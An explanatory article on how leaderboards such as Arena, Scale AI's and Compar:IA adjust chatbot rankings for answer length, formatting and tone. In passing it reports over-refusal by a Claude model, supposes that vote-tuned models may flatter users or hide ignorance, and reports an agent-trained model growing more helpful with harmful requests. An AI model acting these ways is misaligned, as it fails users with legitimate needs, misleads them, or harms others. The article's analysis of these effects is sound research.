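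Some statistical models give ties a separate probability. The half-win rule instead counts a tie as half a win for each answer. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the manual for a statistics package by Heather Turner and David Firth, calls this rule crude but simple. In the examples where the manual uses it, the rule gave results very similar to those of the more elaborate models after rescaling.

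Counting a vote of "both are bad" as half a win is harder to justify, because a voter who finds both answers wrong may not have compared them. Huang and colleagues count it this way, and such votes made up 10% of those they accepted in the first round.

The fit also depends on how often each pair of models is compared. Chiang and colleagues describe a sampling rule for Arena that favours pairs where one more vote would narrow the uncertainty most. New models also start with few votes, and models that leave the site can't collect any more. This uneven sampling would affect only the precision of the scores if the Bradley-Terry formula were exactly right for every pair. Because the formula is an approximation, the scores themselves also depend on which pairs have the most votes, and a pair with 1,000 battles has twenty times the influence of a pair with 50.

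Arena uses inverse-frequency weights, so a pair of models with 50 battles counts as much in total as a pair with 1,000. Each battle in the smaller group then counts twenty times as much as one in the larger group, so a few odd votes can move the result. When Arena introduced an improved weighting scheme in July 2025, it reported wider confidence intervals and more ties in the ranking. The weights also change the mix of battles that a style coefficient averages over, because battles between rarely paired models count for more.

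### Confidence intervals

Until July 2025, Arena computed its confidence intervals by bootstrapping. The computer draws battles at random from the data, allowing repeats, until it has a new dataset as large as the original. It then fits the ranking to the new dataset and repeats the procedure many times. Huang and colleagues repeat it 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Bootstrapping needs little theory, but it takes a lot of computing on millions of votes.

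Arena now calculates the intervals directly from a single fit. The calculation uses two matrices. H describes how sharply the loss rises as the coefficients move away from their best values, and G describes how much the individual battles disagree about where those values lie. The variances of the estimates are on the diagonal of

H⁻¹ G H⁻¹

Statisticians call this the sandwich formula because G sits between two copies of the same matrix. Chiang and colleagues chose it in their 2024 paper, where it gave smaller intervals than the bootstrap for large samples in a simulation. The leaderboard did not switch to it until 2025. Arena reports that the two methods gave very similar intervals on its data.

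The formula remains usable when the Bradley-Terry model is only approximately right, but the interval then describes the best approximation the model can give. The interval accounts for chance variation in which battles took place, but not for the possibility that longer answers won because they were better. With enough votes, the interval around an adjusted rating can be very narrow even when the adjustment is far too large.

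In their basic form, both methods also treat every vote as independent. But by January 2024 Arena had about 2.7 votes per user on average, and someone who likes long answers probably likes them every time. Resampling users instead of battles would account for this and probably give somewhat wider confidence intervals.

In November 2025, Arena began showing a rank spread beside each model's rank. The best rank a model could have is one plus the number of other models whose whole interval lies above its own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. Two models count as tied if their rank spreads overlap.

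### Correcting for position and company

Sports statisticians have long used the same regression to adjust for home advantage. Turner and Firth's manual adds a column that is +1 if the first team is at home and −1 if the second team is. For seven baseball teams, the coefficient was 0.302, which multiplies the home team's odds of winning by 1.35. On Arena's scale that would be 53 points. The teams' strengths then describe games in which neither team has home advantage.

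In May 2026, Arena added two terms that work this way, for battles that begin partway through an ordinary chat. The site had been turning 10% of ordinary chats into such battles since March. The feature for the left-hand advantage is called `is_direct_battle`, which suggests a column with a 1 for each of these battles and a 0 for all others. An outcome of 1 means the left answer won, so the coefficient on such a column measures the advantage of being on the left.

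The other feature, `same_org_indicator`, marks battles that include a model from the company whose model wrote the chat's earlier answers. Arena has published neither coefficient, so outsiders can't tell how much the features matter. Both apply to the text, vision, search and document rankings.

Position is much easier to correct for than length. If the site randomly chooses which model's answer goes on the left, position is unrelated to answer quality, so its coefficient measures only the effect of position. Even without the correction, no model would gain much, because each would be on the left about half the time.

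The company term raises a problem more like the one with length. A model from the same company as the one that gave the earlier answers may have an advantage because its tone matches theirs, which has little to do with its quality. But people chose the model they were chatting with, and someone who chose a Claude model may prefer how Claude models answer. In that case, the term removes part of a real preference. The coefficient is still identifiable, because the same model sometimes continues its own company's chats and sometimes another's.

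These votes also include no ties, unlike the older ones, because Arena discards a battle from an ordinary chat if the user skips the vote. As these votes make up more of the data, fewer ties pull the models' strengths together, so the gaps between them could widen slightly even if voters' preferences stay the same.

### The Arena-Rank package

In December 2025 Arena, then called LMArena, publicly released Arena-Rank, the Python package that computes its leaderboards. It replaced older, unmaintained code. The package contains the ordinary Bradley-Terry model and an extended version that takes extra columns, which the company uses for style control. It also applies the weighting scheme and calculates intervals directly. The company says it runs more than 30 times as fast as the old code, partly because it no longer needs the bootstrap.

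The package separates preparing the data from fitting the model, so an analyst can load the votes once and then fit several rankings to try different sets of style features.

The short example in the documentation uses only the names of the two models and the winner, from a set of votes that LMArena released in July 2025, so it doesn't adjust for style. A separate notebook covers style control. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* page shows the example's results, with Gemini 2.5 Pro first at 1124.07 and a variance of 10.85. The square root of the variance is 3.29, and 1.96 times that is 6.46, so the 95% interval runs from 1117.6 to 1130.5.

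An earlier preview of the same model is second at 1097.9, with a much larger variance of 65.7 and an interval from 1082.0 to 1113.8. Of the other nine models in the printed list, five have intervals that reach above 1082.0, including one whose interval is entirely above this model's. Its rank spread is therefore 2 to 6, counting only the ten printed models.

Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), presents the package as a way for anyone to audit the leaderboard. Because Arena publishes only a fraction of its votes, outsiders can test the method and refit the released votes, but they can't reproduce the live ranking exactly.

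### Checks for judging a fit

- Look for the standard deviation of each feature as well as its coefficient. Without it, a coefficient of 0.249 can't be translated into a number of tokens or a ratio of lengths.
- Count the battles in which the two models' answers were about equally long. If there are very few for some pair, the adjusted gap between those models is an extrapolation.
- Remove one style feature at a time and fit again. Changes in the coefficients matter less than changes in the gaps between models.
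- Compare predicted and actual win shares for small, medium and large differences in length, and do the same within each type of task.
- Fit the votes with ties as half-wins and again without ties, and see whether any models change places.
- Resample by user if the data identify users, and check how much wider the intervals become.

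## How rankings change on public leaderboards

In July 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini, a small model. Early votes put it near the top of Chatbot Arena, among much larger and more expensive models, and some people began to doubt the ranking. LMSYS opened its August post on style control by asking why GPT-4o-mini did so well and why Claude ranked lower than people's own experience suggested it should.

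Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a commentary from that summer, draws on a sample of GPT-4o-mini's battles that LMSYS shared, particularly those against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It attributes the result to GPT-4o-mini's distinctive lists and line breaks, and to Claude refusing slightly too many requests. Style control can adjust only for the lists. A voter who gets an answer from one model and a refusal from the other has good reason to pick the answer, whatever its formatting.

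### Small models near the top

LMSYS ranked the models from votes alone, then with length controlled, with markdown controlled, and with both. Here are ten of the twenty models in its overall table:

| Model | Votes alone | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
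| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April preview) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |

With length and formatting both controlled, GPT-4o-mini fell five places and xAI's Grok-2-mini fell twelve, while Claude 3 Opus rose six. Llama 3.1 405B stayed sixth overall and rose only from fourth to third on hard prompts in LMSYS's tables, although LMSYS says it rose substantially.

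Ranks can make small changes look large. Five models shared sixth place in the raw ranking, so a few rating points could have moved any of them several places. The tables contain no ratings, so it is hard to tell whether Grok-2-mini lost 20 points or 60.

Controlling for markdown alone moved Claude 3 Opus eight places, while controlling for length alone moved it only two, even though length had by far the largest coefficient. How much a model gains or loses depends on both the coefficient and how unusual its answers are. Claude 3 Opus presumably wrote answers of fairly ordinary length with little markdown. The markdown coefficients are also larger when length is missing from the regression, so a markdown-only adjustment gives extra credit to a model that writes plain text, even if its answers are long.

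On hard prompts, a category that LMSYS ranks separately, the small models fell as well, GPT-4o-mini by seven places and Grok-2-mini by eight:

| Model, hard prompts | Votes alone | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4 | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 5 | 12 | 8 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The adjustment had more than a small effect on difficult questions, even though people who ask them might be expected to care less about appearance. Perhaps they can't check a difficult answer and so rely on appearance more. Or difficult questions may need longer answers, in which case the adjustment took away credit that GPT-4o-mini had earned. The votes fit either explanation.

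The adjusted ranking agreed better with what people said about Claude, which is weak evidence in its favour. Style control can wrongly attribute a loss to a short answer when a refusal caused it, so Claude could have risen partly because the adjustment offset losses from refusals.

### Tone and emoji

By early 2025, newer chatbots had become more expressive. Chen and colleagues added emoji counts and five classes of tone to the regression to test whether expressiveness helped the models' ratings. When they controlled for all these features, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7, which has a more neutral style, rose noticeably.

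Another fit included only emoji and tone. The coefficient for a very positive tone rose from 0.029 to 0.042, and the one for a neutral tone fell from −0.026 to −0.046. Cheerful answers are probably longer and more formatted on average, so the tone coefficients include some of the effect of length and formatting when those features are left out. Emoji had a coefficient of almost zero in both fits, so these votes don't support attributing a chatbot's high rank to its use of emoji.

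Chen and colleagues also counted wins directly and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 98 points, and beat negative ones 78% of the time. These percentages are not adjusted for which models wrote the answers, so if the newer models were both more cheerful and more capable, some of the 98 points came from capability.

Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests that users sometimes ask for negative answers, with prompts such as "Roast me". A model that writes a good roast has done what the user asked, but adjusting for tone would attribute part of its win to style.

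Tone can also correlate with correctness. Chen and colleagues illustrate negative tone with a chatbot's answer to a puzzle about a girl named Sally, who has three brothers with two sisters each. The chatbot tells the user that there was no need to say Sally is a girl, then concludes that she has seven sisters. The right answer is one. A voter who rejected this answer may have disliked the tone, the arithmetic or both. If irritable answers are often wrong, the tone coefficient includes a penalty for being wrong.

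### The adjusted ranking becomes the default

According to Huang and colleagues, style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. The search ranking later became an exception. Before then, visitors saw the adjusted ranking only if they looked for it.

An early 2025 copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face illustrates how much the choice of default could matter. Three models shared 15th place in the raw ranking. With style control, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode was 4th, Gemini 1.5 Pro was 18th, and OpenAI's o1-mini was 23rd. Claude and o1-mini ended up 19 places apart, although their raw ratings were nearly equal, at 1302 and 1304.

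The differences were smaller at the top. In Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard*, a copy of Arena's data from 25 June 2025, two Google models ranked first and second both with and without style control. Four models shared third place in the raw ranking. With style control, one of the two OpenAI models rose to joint second and the other stayed third, while the DeepSeek model fell to sixth and the xAI model to seventh. Arena's public dataset includes both versions of the text ranking, so anyone can make this comparison for the current leaderboard.

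The adjusted order of five 2024 models was unchanged more than a year later. In October 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet 72nd, Llama 3.1 405B 76th, Claude 3 Opus 96th, GPT-4o-mini 102nd and Grok-2-mini 117th. LMSYS's full adjustment had put them in the same order in August 2024, when the raw ranking had four of them tied and Claude 3 Opus well behind. So the first adjusted ranking wasn't a fluke of one month's votes, but the order could still be wrong, since any bias in the method would have affected both rankings.

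The votes behind the ranking have changed too. In May 2026, Arena began counting battles that start in the middle of ordinary chats. It noted that these battles lean towards longer queries, harder prompts, coding and instruction following. A length coefficient fitted to the new mix of votes therefore reflects different kinds of tasks from one fitted in 2024, even if voters' opinions of long answers have not changed.

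### A model tuned for voters

The Llama 4 Maverick that dropped in Chen and colleagues' ranking was an experimental version, not the model that Meta released. Meta had tuned this version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, for conversation and entered it in the arena in April 2025. On 8 April, LMArena published a collection of the experimental version's battles so that people could read the answers.

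The released version did much worse. It ranked 86th in LMArena's October 2025 overview, ten places below Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released the year before. On another leaderboard, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), it came last of thirteen models without adjustment and tied for twelfth with adjustment. Its low position therefore doesn't depend on Arena's voters or on style control.

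Controlling for style and tone lowered the experimental version's rank, as it should for a model whose manner appeals to voters. But this adjustment can only remove the effects of features included in the regression. A model tuned to win votes might also agree with the user more readily, make more jokes, or avoid admitting that it doesn't know, all without longer answers or more formatting. Comparing the two versions' adjusted ratings would give a rough idea of how much the adjustment leaves out, though the tuning may also have changed the model's abilities.

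LMArena lets companies test unreleased models in the arena under anonymous names. If a company then releases the model, the leaderboard marks its score as preliminary until the model has enough new votes. LMArena introduced this mark in September 2025. It helps readers judge whether a rating describes the model they can use, but it doesn't stop a company from tuning the released model for voters.

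### Loading time

Scale AI, which sells training data to AI companies, runs a chat application that occasionally interrupts users to ask them to compare an answer from their current model with one from another model. The company's regression controls for the length of each answer and its number of markdown elements. It also controls for how long each answer takes to load, because users watch both answers appear, and for any advantage of the model the user was already chatting with.

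Length had a large effect on these users too. When the left answer was 2,000 tokens longer than the right one, it won 67% of the time, and when it was 2,000 tokens shorter, it won 20%. These are some of the ranks from September 2025:

| Model | Unadjusted | Loading time only | Length only | Markdown only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
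| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 12 |

Adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro out of first place and GPT-5 Chat into it. OpenAI's o3 is a good case for adjusting for markdown. It often writes plain text when used through OpenAI's API, and Scale AI didn't ask it for formatting. A user could probably fix this with a line in the prompt, so it seems unfair to penalize o3 for it. Controlling for markdown alone lifted o3 from ninth to fifth.

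The effect of loading time is more puzzling, because users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may associate the wait with careful thought, but says an unmeasured factor could also explain the preference. Adjusting for loading time lowers thinking models the most, since they reason at length before they answer. Controlling for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 in thinking mode from second to seventh, but it ranked third when the regression also included length and markdown. Long answers take longer to load, so controlling for loading time alone probably also removes some of the effect of length.

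This correction is fair if users preferred slower answers merely because the wait impressed them, but it takes away credit for thinking if the model used the time to work out a better answer. When Scale AI compared thinking and ordinary versions of the same Claude models head to head, thinking helped on difficult prompts but had little effect on easier ones. If users just liked waiting, the thinking versions should have had an advantage on easy prompts too, so at least some of the benefit seems to come from better answers. Difficult prompts were too rare for that benefit to affect the overall ranking.

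### When the adjustment decides the winner

In RSI Arena, AI agents trained chat models, and visitors compared them online and at COLM 2026, a conference on language models. It had far fewer votes than Arena. In the second round, NVIDIA's own model was first without style control, ahead of the runner-up in 99.5% of the resampled datasets. Huang and colleagues also collected 65 extra battles between it and the model that GPT-6 Astra had trained. NVIDIA's model won 39 and lost 18. Counting the other eight as half-wins gives it a 66% win rate, or a lead of about 116 points in those battles. With style control, the two models are 7 points apart in the full set of second-round votes.

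Anyone judging whether the agent matched NVIDIA's engineers has to rely on the style coefficients, which are uncertain because they were estimated from about a thousand votes. For two models whose answers differ in length by one standard deviation, the 95% interval for the length adjustment was −6 to 64 points in the first round and 42 to 97 points in the second. The first interval includes zero, so length may have made no difference in that round.

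Borrowing Arena's coefficients, which come from many more votes, wouldn't have solved this. A small arena has to choose between a noisy estimate from its own voters and a precise one from another site's voters, whose preferences may differ. Arena's 2024 coefficient for length, worth about 43 points, lies within both intervals, though only just in the second round. Its coefficient for list items, worth about 5 points, lies below both intervals for that feature. Part of the difference could come from the standard deviations, which may not match between the two sites, or these voters may have liked lists more.

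### One coefficient for people who disagree

A pooled ranking also averages over people with different tastes. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted in at least 25 battles. They compared each personal ranking with the pooled one using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings and 0.04 with Bradley-Terry, where 66 of the 115 users were below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the pooled ranking is a poor guide for most individuals.

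People probably disagree less than these numbers suggest. Both methods used the same votes, so the users' tastes can't explain why one correlation is ten times the other. A more likely reason is that each user cast few votes. The average user wrote 59 different prompts, and the data covered about 20 models. If a user had one battle per prompt and met every model equally often, each model would have been in about six battles. With six battles against equal opponents, luck alone typically moves a rating by around 140 points. Bradley-Terry can give a model an extreme rating after one or two lucky wins, while the Elo method starts every model at the same rating and moves it by at most 32 points per vote. Even if all 115 users had identical tastes, their personal rankings would have differed a good deal. Splitting one user's votes in half and comparing the two rankings would show how much of the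 disagreement is noise.

Still, people probably don't all want answers of the same length. Gârbacea and colleagues give the example of a software developer who wants short, precise answers with code and a writer who wants elaborate ones. A single length coefficient is a compromise between the two, so it overcorrects for length in the developer's votes and undercorrects in the writer's. It is also a compromise between factual lookups and explanations.

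Frequent voters also count for more in the average. Among the 115 users, the most active wrote 380 prompts and the least active 25, so one person's taste can have about fifteen times the weight of another's. This is less of a problem for Scale AI, where users with fewer than 20 battles cast 95% of the votes. But about 60% of its participants voted in three battles or fewer, which is far too few to estimate a length coefficient for each person. Analysts might be able to group users by the kind of prompt they write and fit a coefficient for each group.

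### What a default adjustment rewards

Developers watch these leaderboards, so the default view affects what they build. When the raw ranking was the default, a company could gain places by having its model write longer answers and use more bold type. With style control, a model gains little or nothing from votes it wins only because its answers are longer, as Li and colleagues found when they asked Llama for more detail.

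The default can also encourage answers that are too short. At Arena's 2024 coefficient, a model that shortens its answers by one standard deviation gains about 43 points from the adjustment. If the shorter answers lower its unadjusted rating by only 20 points, its adjusted rating rises by 23, even though voters like it less. A company could look for the kinds of question where its users mind brevity least and shorten those answers. This would sometimes improve them by removing padding, but the company would also gain by leaving out a useful warning if few voters noticed it was missing.

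Arena's four features don't adjust for a cheerful or flattering tone. Arena said in April 2025 that it would soon add sentiment control to every category, but when Huang and colleagues followed its method in October 2026, they controlled only for length, headers, list items and bold. A company that tunes its model to sound enthusiastic would keep any votes it gains that way, except those due to extra length or formatting.

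Interconnects also observed in 2024 that rankings on Chatbot Arena correlated with how readily a model complied with requests. Voters are right to punish unnecessary refusals, but someone who makes a harmful request will probably vote for the model that helped, and style control does not correct for this.

The agents in RSI Arena faced some of these incentives directly, because they received the votes on their own models before the second round. Eight of the ten models then moved closer to NVIDIA's model in the adjusted ranking, and the median gain across all ten was 28 points. Their benchmark scores hardly changed, and the models that gained most with voters weren't the ones that gained most on benchmarks. The extra training may have made the models more pleasant or useful in ways the benchmarks don't measure, or more appealing in ways the four style features don't capture. Huang and colleagues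 also ran StrongREJECT, which gives a model a higher score the more it helps with harmful requests. The model trained by the agent MiniMax M3.1 Flash went from 2.6 to 24.5. The votes may not have caused this increase, but style control has no term that would lower the model's rating for it.

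## A full analysis of 137,000 French votes

When the French government published its first chatbot ranking in November 2025, Mistral Medium 3.1, a French model, came first, ahead of two small, fast Google models. LeBigData's *La France dévoile son classement des IA... et c'est du gros bullshit* (2025) ridiculed the result and pointed out that nobody had audited the ranking for linguistic, cultural or national influences. Patriotism is an unlikely explanation, because the site hides the models' names until after the vote. Mistral's models may write better French, but they also use a lot of markdown, which could have helped them win votes.

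In a preprint dated 30 September 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues estimated how much formatting and other features of presentation affect the ranking produced by the Compar:IA arena. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA, and his two co-authors are at Université Paris Dauphine-PSL. Compar:IA has an interest in its leaderboard looking sound, though the study's conclusions don't make it look especially good. The code and measurements are public, so others can rerun the regressions.

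### The arena and its voters

The French Ministry of Culture and DINUM, the state's digital directorate, opened Compar:IA in October 2024. It works much like Arena. Users need no account and only have to tick a consent box, according to *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026). Schools and universities use the site widely, and about a third of the prompts concern science, technology or education. Many voters are probably pupils and students, but nobody knows how many.

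The study uses a public release of the arena's data from 8 July 2026, with 641,277 conversation turns and about 208,000 votes and other reactions. Zilinskas and colleagues kept the French conversations in which the visitor preferred one model, dropping ties. They used only the last preference if a visitor expressed several in one conversation. This left 137,293 battles. They then removed models with fewer than 100 battles, leaving 137,113 battles among 116 models.

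The site paired the models at random in 72% of the battles, and users chose the pair in another 19%. Most of the rest were deliberate pairings of a large model with a small one. Position made no difference, as the model labelled A won 49.94% of the time.

To measure style, Zilinskas and colleagues had to leave out everything that came after the vote. The data has one row per turn and records the turn on which the visitor reacted, so they joined each model's messages up to that turn and added up the token counts over the same turns. If someone voted after three turns, the text and length of all three answers count.

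### Formatting features alone and together

The researchers measured five formatting features and fitted the Bradley-Terry regression with each one separately, then with all five together. They report each effect as a change in the odds of winning. A 19% increase in the odds raises a 50% chance of winning to 54%, equivalent to about 30 rating points.

| One standard deviation more of | Alone | All five together | 95% interval, together |
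|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +16.0% to +22.4% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +3.0% to +12.6% |
| List items | +16.8% | +6.6% | +4.5% to +9.0% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +1.5% to +5.4% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | −0.8% to +4.5% |

Every estimate shrinks in the joint fit because answers with a lot of one feature tend to have a lot of the others. Take an invented case with only bold and headers. Suppose their coefficients are 0.17 and 0.09, close to the joint estimates above, and their correlation is 0.6. If the analyst leaves bold out, the coefficient on headers comes out at roughly

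0.09 + 0.6 × 0.17 = 0.19

Leaving bold out raises the estimated increase in the odds from headers from 9% to 21%. Leaving headers out raises the bold coefficient only from 0.17 to about 0.22, or from a 19% to a 25% increase in the odds. The header estimate rises more because bold has the larger coefficient. This probably also explains why, in the real data, the estimates for headers and lists fall by about 60% and the estimate for bold falls by only 30%.

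Combining the separate estimates would therefore count the same votes several times. For an answer one standard deviation ahead on all five features, multiplying the separate estimates gives more than double the odds, while the joint fit gives a 44% increase.

Zilinskas and colleagues also tested whether the effect of one formatting feature depends on another, for example whether bold helps more in an answer that has headers. They added the product of each pair of features to the regression, ten in all, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests. The check could have missed some combinations because several features are rare, but it gives some support to Arena's simpler formula, which leaves these products out.

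### Adding length and vocabulary

The full adjustment has thirteen features. Besides formatting and length, it includes three readability formulas, two measures of sentence length, and two measures of vocabulary variety.

The simpler vocabulary measure, the type-token ratio, divides the number of different words in an answer by the total number of words. It falls as answers get longer, because common words such as "de" and "la" repeat. The moving-average type-token ratio, or MATTR, avoids most of this problem. It computes the ratio for words 1 to 50, then for words 2 to 51, and so on, and takes the average. If the 50-word stretches contain 40 different words on average, the MATTR is 0.8, whether the answer has 100 words or 1,000.

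MATTR needs at least 50 words, and some of the readability scores were missing too, so the full model uses 127,092 battles. On those battles, the estimates were:

| One standard deviation more of | Formatting only | All thirteen features |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | +20.4% | +11.0% |
| Headers | – | +6.8% |
| List items | – | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Length | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety (MATTR) | – | +16.8% |
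| Type-token ratio | – | −26.3% |

Bold loses almost half of its estimate, since longer answers contain more bold phrases. Lists lose nearly all of theirs.

The 8.3% estimate for length is not a good measure of how much French voters favour long answers. It is surprisingly small compared with the estimate from Arena, where length mattered far more than formatting. One reason is that Arena measures length differently. Another is probably that the French regression includes the type-token ratio, which falls as answers get longer. The ratio's large negative coefficient means that answers with the low ratios typical of long texts tend to win, so the regression attributes part of the advantage of long answers to the ratio. When Zilinskas and colleagues added length to the formatting features without the language measures, length had the largest coefficient of all.

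The advantage of extra length also depends on how long the answers already are. A standard deviation of extra length came with 44.6% higher odds of being preferred among answers shorter than the median (691 tokens), but only 6.3% higher odds among longer answers. Arena's relative length differences are meant to account for this, but the French study uses raw differences.

Vocabulary variety is a better measure because it has almost no correlation with length. Zilinskas and colleagues tried leaving out function words, leaving out capitalised words, and using another formula, and the estimate stayed between 11.7% and 13.3%. They still don't call it richness of vocabulary, because an answer with many technical terms also scores high, and voters may have liked such an answer for covering more of the subject.

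Some of the apparent effect of style comes from differences between models. When the regression leaves out model strengths, an increase of one standard deviation in average sentence length goes with 23.7% higher odds of winning. Including them reduces the figure to 2.3%, which is no longer significant. Models that win often also tend to write longer sentences, but a model does hardly any better in the battles where its sentences are longer than usual. Including model strengths also reduces the figure for bold from 29.1% to 11.0%, and the figure for vocabulary variety from 32.3% to 16.8%.

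Individual votes are still hard to predict from these features. The regression that uses only formatting identifies the winner in 63.5% of the battles it was fitted to, and the regression that uses all thirteen features does so in 64.2%. But a small advantage repeated over thousands of battles can move a model a long way in the ranking.

### Which models moved

| Model | Raw rank | Rank with formatting fixed | Places moved, full adjustment |
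|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 15 | – |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 3 | 24 | down 33 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 9 | 33 | down 35 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 37 | 56 | down 48 |
| GPT-5.3 | 45 | 27 | up 43 |
| o4-mini | 76 | 63 | up 13 with formatting fixed, up 28 in full |

Mistral Medium 2508, also called Mistral Medium 3.1, led the government's first ranking. With formatting held fixed, it and the other two Mistral models in the table drop out of the top ten. Under the full adjustment, which uses the smaller set of battles, 36 of the 116 models move by at least ten places. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises 34 places and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rises 28.

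As on Arena, these changes in rank look large partly because many models have similar ratings. In the 16 June 2026 ranking in compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard*, the tenth model had 1114 points and the thirtieth had 1069, so losing 45 points would have moved the tenth model down about twenty places. The ratings as a whole changed much less than the ranks of a few models. The ratings with formatting held fixed had a correlation of 0.985 with the raw ratings.

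The full adjustment is harder to defend than the one for formatting. It holds vocabulary variety fixed, so a model that keeps repeating itself regains points it lost for repetition, and few readers would consider repetition just a matter of presentation.

### The live leaderboard in July 2026

Compar:IA's public leaderboard now applies style control by default, and visitors can switch it off. On 27 July 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues recorded the ranks of five models both ways:

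| Model | Without style control | With style control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |

These ranks come from a different set of votes than the study used. The live page ranked 112 models and counted about 242,000 reactions, including ties, while the study analysed only decisive French votes from the 8 July release. GPT-5.3 gains 46 places on the live page, which controls for both length and formatting, and 18 in the study when only formatting is held fixed. The added control for length may explain much of the difference, but these two figures aren't enough to tell.

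The adjusted ranking better fits the expectation that GPT-5.3 is the best of the five, but this is weak evidence, like Claude's rise on Arena in 2024, because the expectation comes from outside the votes. The Gemini results are also a reason to doubt the adjusted ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 154.90 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 140.33. Yet Pro ranks ten places below Flash without style control and fifteen places below with it.

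### Longer conversations and different tasks

Bold was a much weaker predictor of votes in longer conversations. In the formatting-only model, one standard deviation of extra bold came with 30.1% higher odds when the visitor voted after a single turn and 7.4% when they voted after two or more. About 11% of battles belong to the second group. With all thirteen features in the regression, the pattern was similar:

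| One standard deviation more of | One turn | Two or more turns |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | +15.8% | +3.1% |
| Headers | +8.6% | +3.5% |
| Length | +10.9% | +7.7% |
| Vocabulary variety (MATTR) | +16.2% | +13.7% |

The drops for bold and headers are statistically significant, and those for length and vocabulary are not.

Zilinskas and colleagues hypothesize that bold and headers help voters find the main points, and that formatting matters less once voters have seen how each model follows instructions and responds to corrections. The 2018 meta-analysis that found headings and emphasis useful for learning also tested whether they help less when the learner already knows the subject, and didn't find that they do. This result doesn't support the hypothesis, but it doesn't refute it either, because a learner's prior knowledge isn't the same as a voter's experience of two chatbots.

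The visitors also chose whether to continue. Those who did may have had harder tasks or found both first answers lacking, and they might have paid little attention to bold type from the start.

The way bold phrases are counted could also contribute. In a conversation with three turns, the count covers three answers, so ten extra bold phrases may be spread too thinly for anyone to notice. But length also adds up over the turns, and its association with winning fell much less.

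Bold also varied by subject, from +15.0% for education to +63.7% for politics and government. It was positive in all fourteen subjects that had enough votes. To compare tasks instead of subjects, the researchers sorted the opening prompts with lists of French keywords:

| Task | Battles | Bold | Code blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 44,870 | +26.7%* | −1.0% |
| Writing | 12,587 | +15.1%* | −6.1%* |
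| Code | 9,749 | +28.1%* | +13.1%* |
| Summarisation | 2,943 | +34.7%* | −4.5% |
| Advice | 2,618 | +38.9%* | −1.5% |
| Translation | 2,451 | −11.8% | +23.2%* |

An asterisk means that the 95% interval excludes zero. Code blocks had almost no association with winning across all battles, but they had a clear advantage on programming questions and a disadvantage in ordinary writing. A leaderboard with one coefficient for code blocks would adjust in the wrong direction for one of these two categories.

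The differences between tasks are only suggestive. Nobody has checked the keyword lists against this data, and about a third of the prompts fitted none of the categories. The study also reports 45 estimates, one for each of five features in each of nine tasks, so two or three intervals would exclude zero by chance even if formatting made no difference in any task.

### Why the estimates aren't causal

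As with length on Arena, the coefficient on bold can include the effect of better content. A model may use more bold on subjects where its answers are better, and the model strengths correct only for its average quality.

Zilinskas and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between a model's raw rating and its average use of bold, lists and headers. Formatting may have raised the ratings, or better models may also tend to format their answers more. Because the ratings come from the same votes, they can't distinguish between these explanations.

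Compar:IA keeps only short-term session identifiers, and the release used in the study includes no user or session identifiers. Researchers therefore can't resample by user or tell whether thirty pupils in a workshop all voted on the same prompts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the intervals indicate.

As a robustness check, Zilinskas and colleagues also computed intervals by resampling whole calendar weeks instead of single battles, which keeps the votes of one workshop together. The interval for bold in the full model was 8.7% to 13.3%, almost the same as before, which is mildly reassuring. The check doesn't account for people who return over many months, and the researchers don't regard it as a substitute for identifying users.

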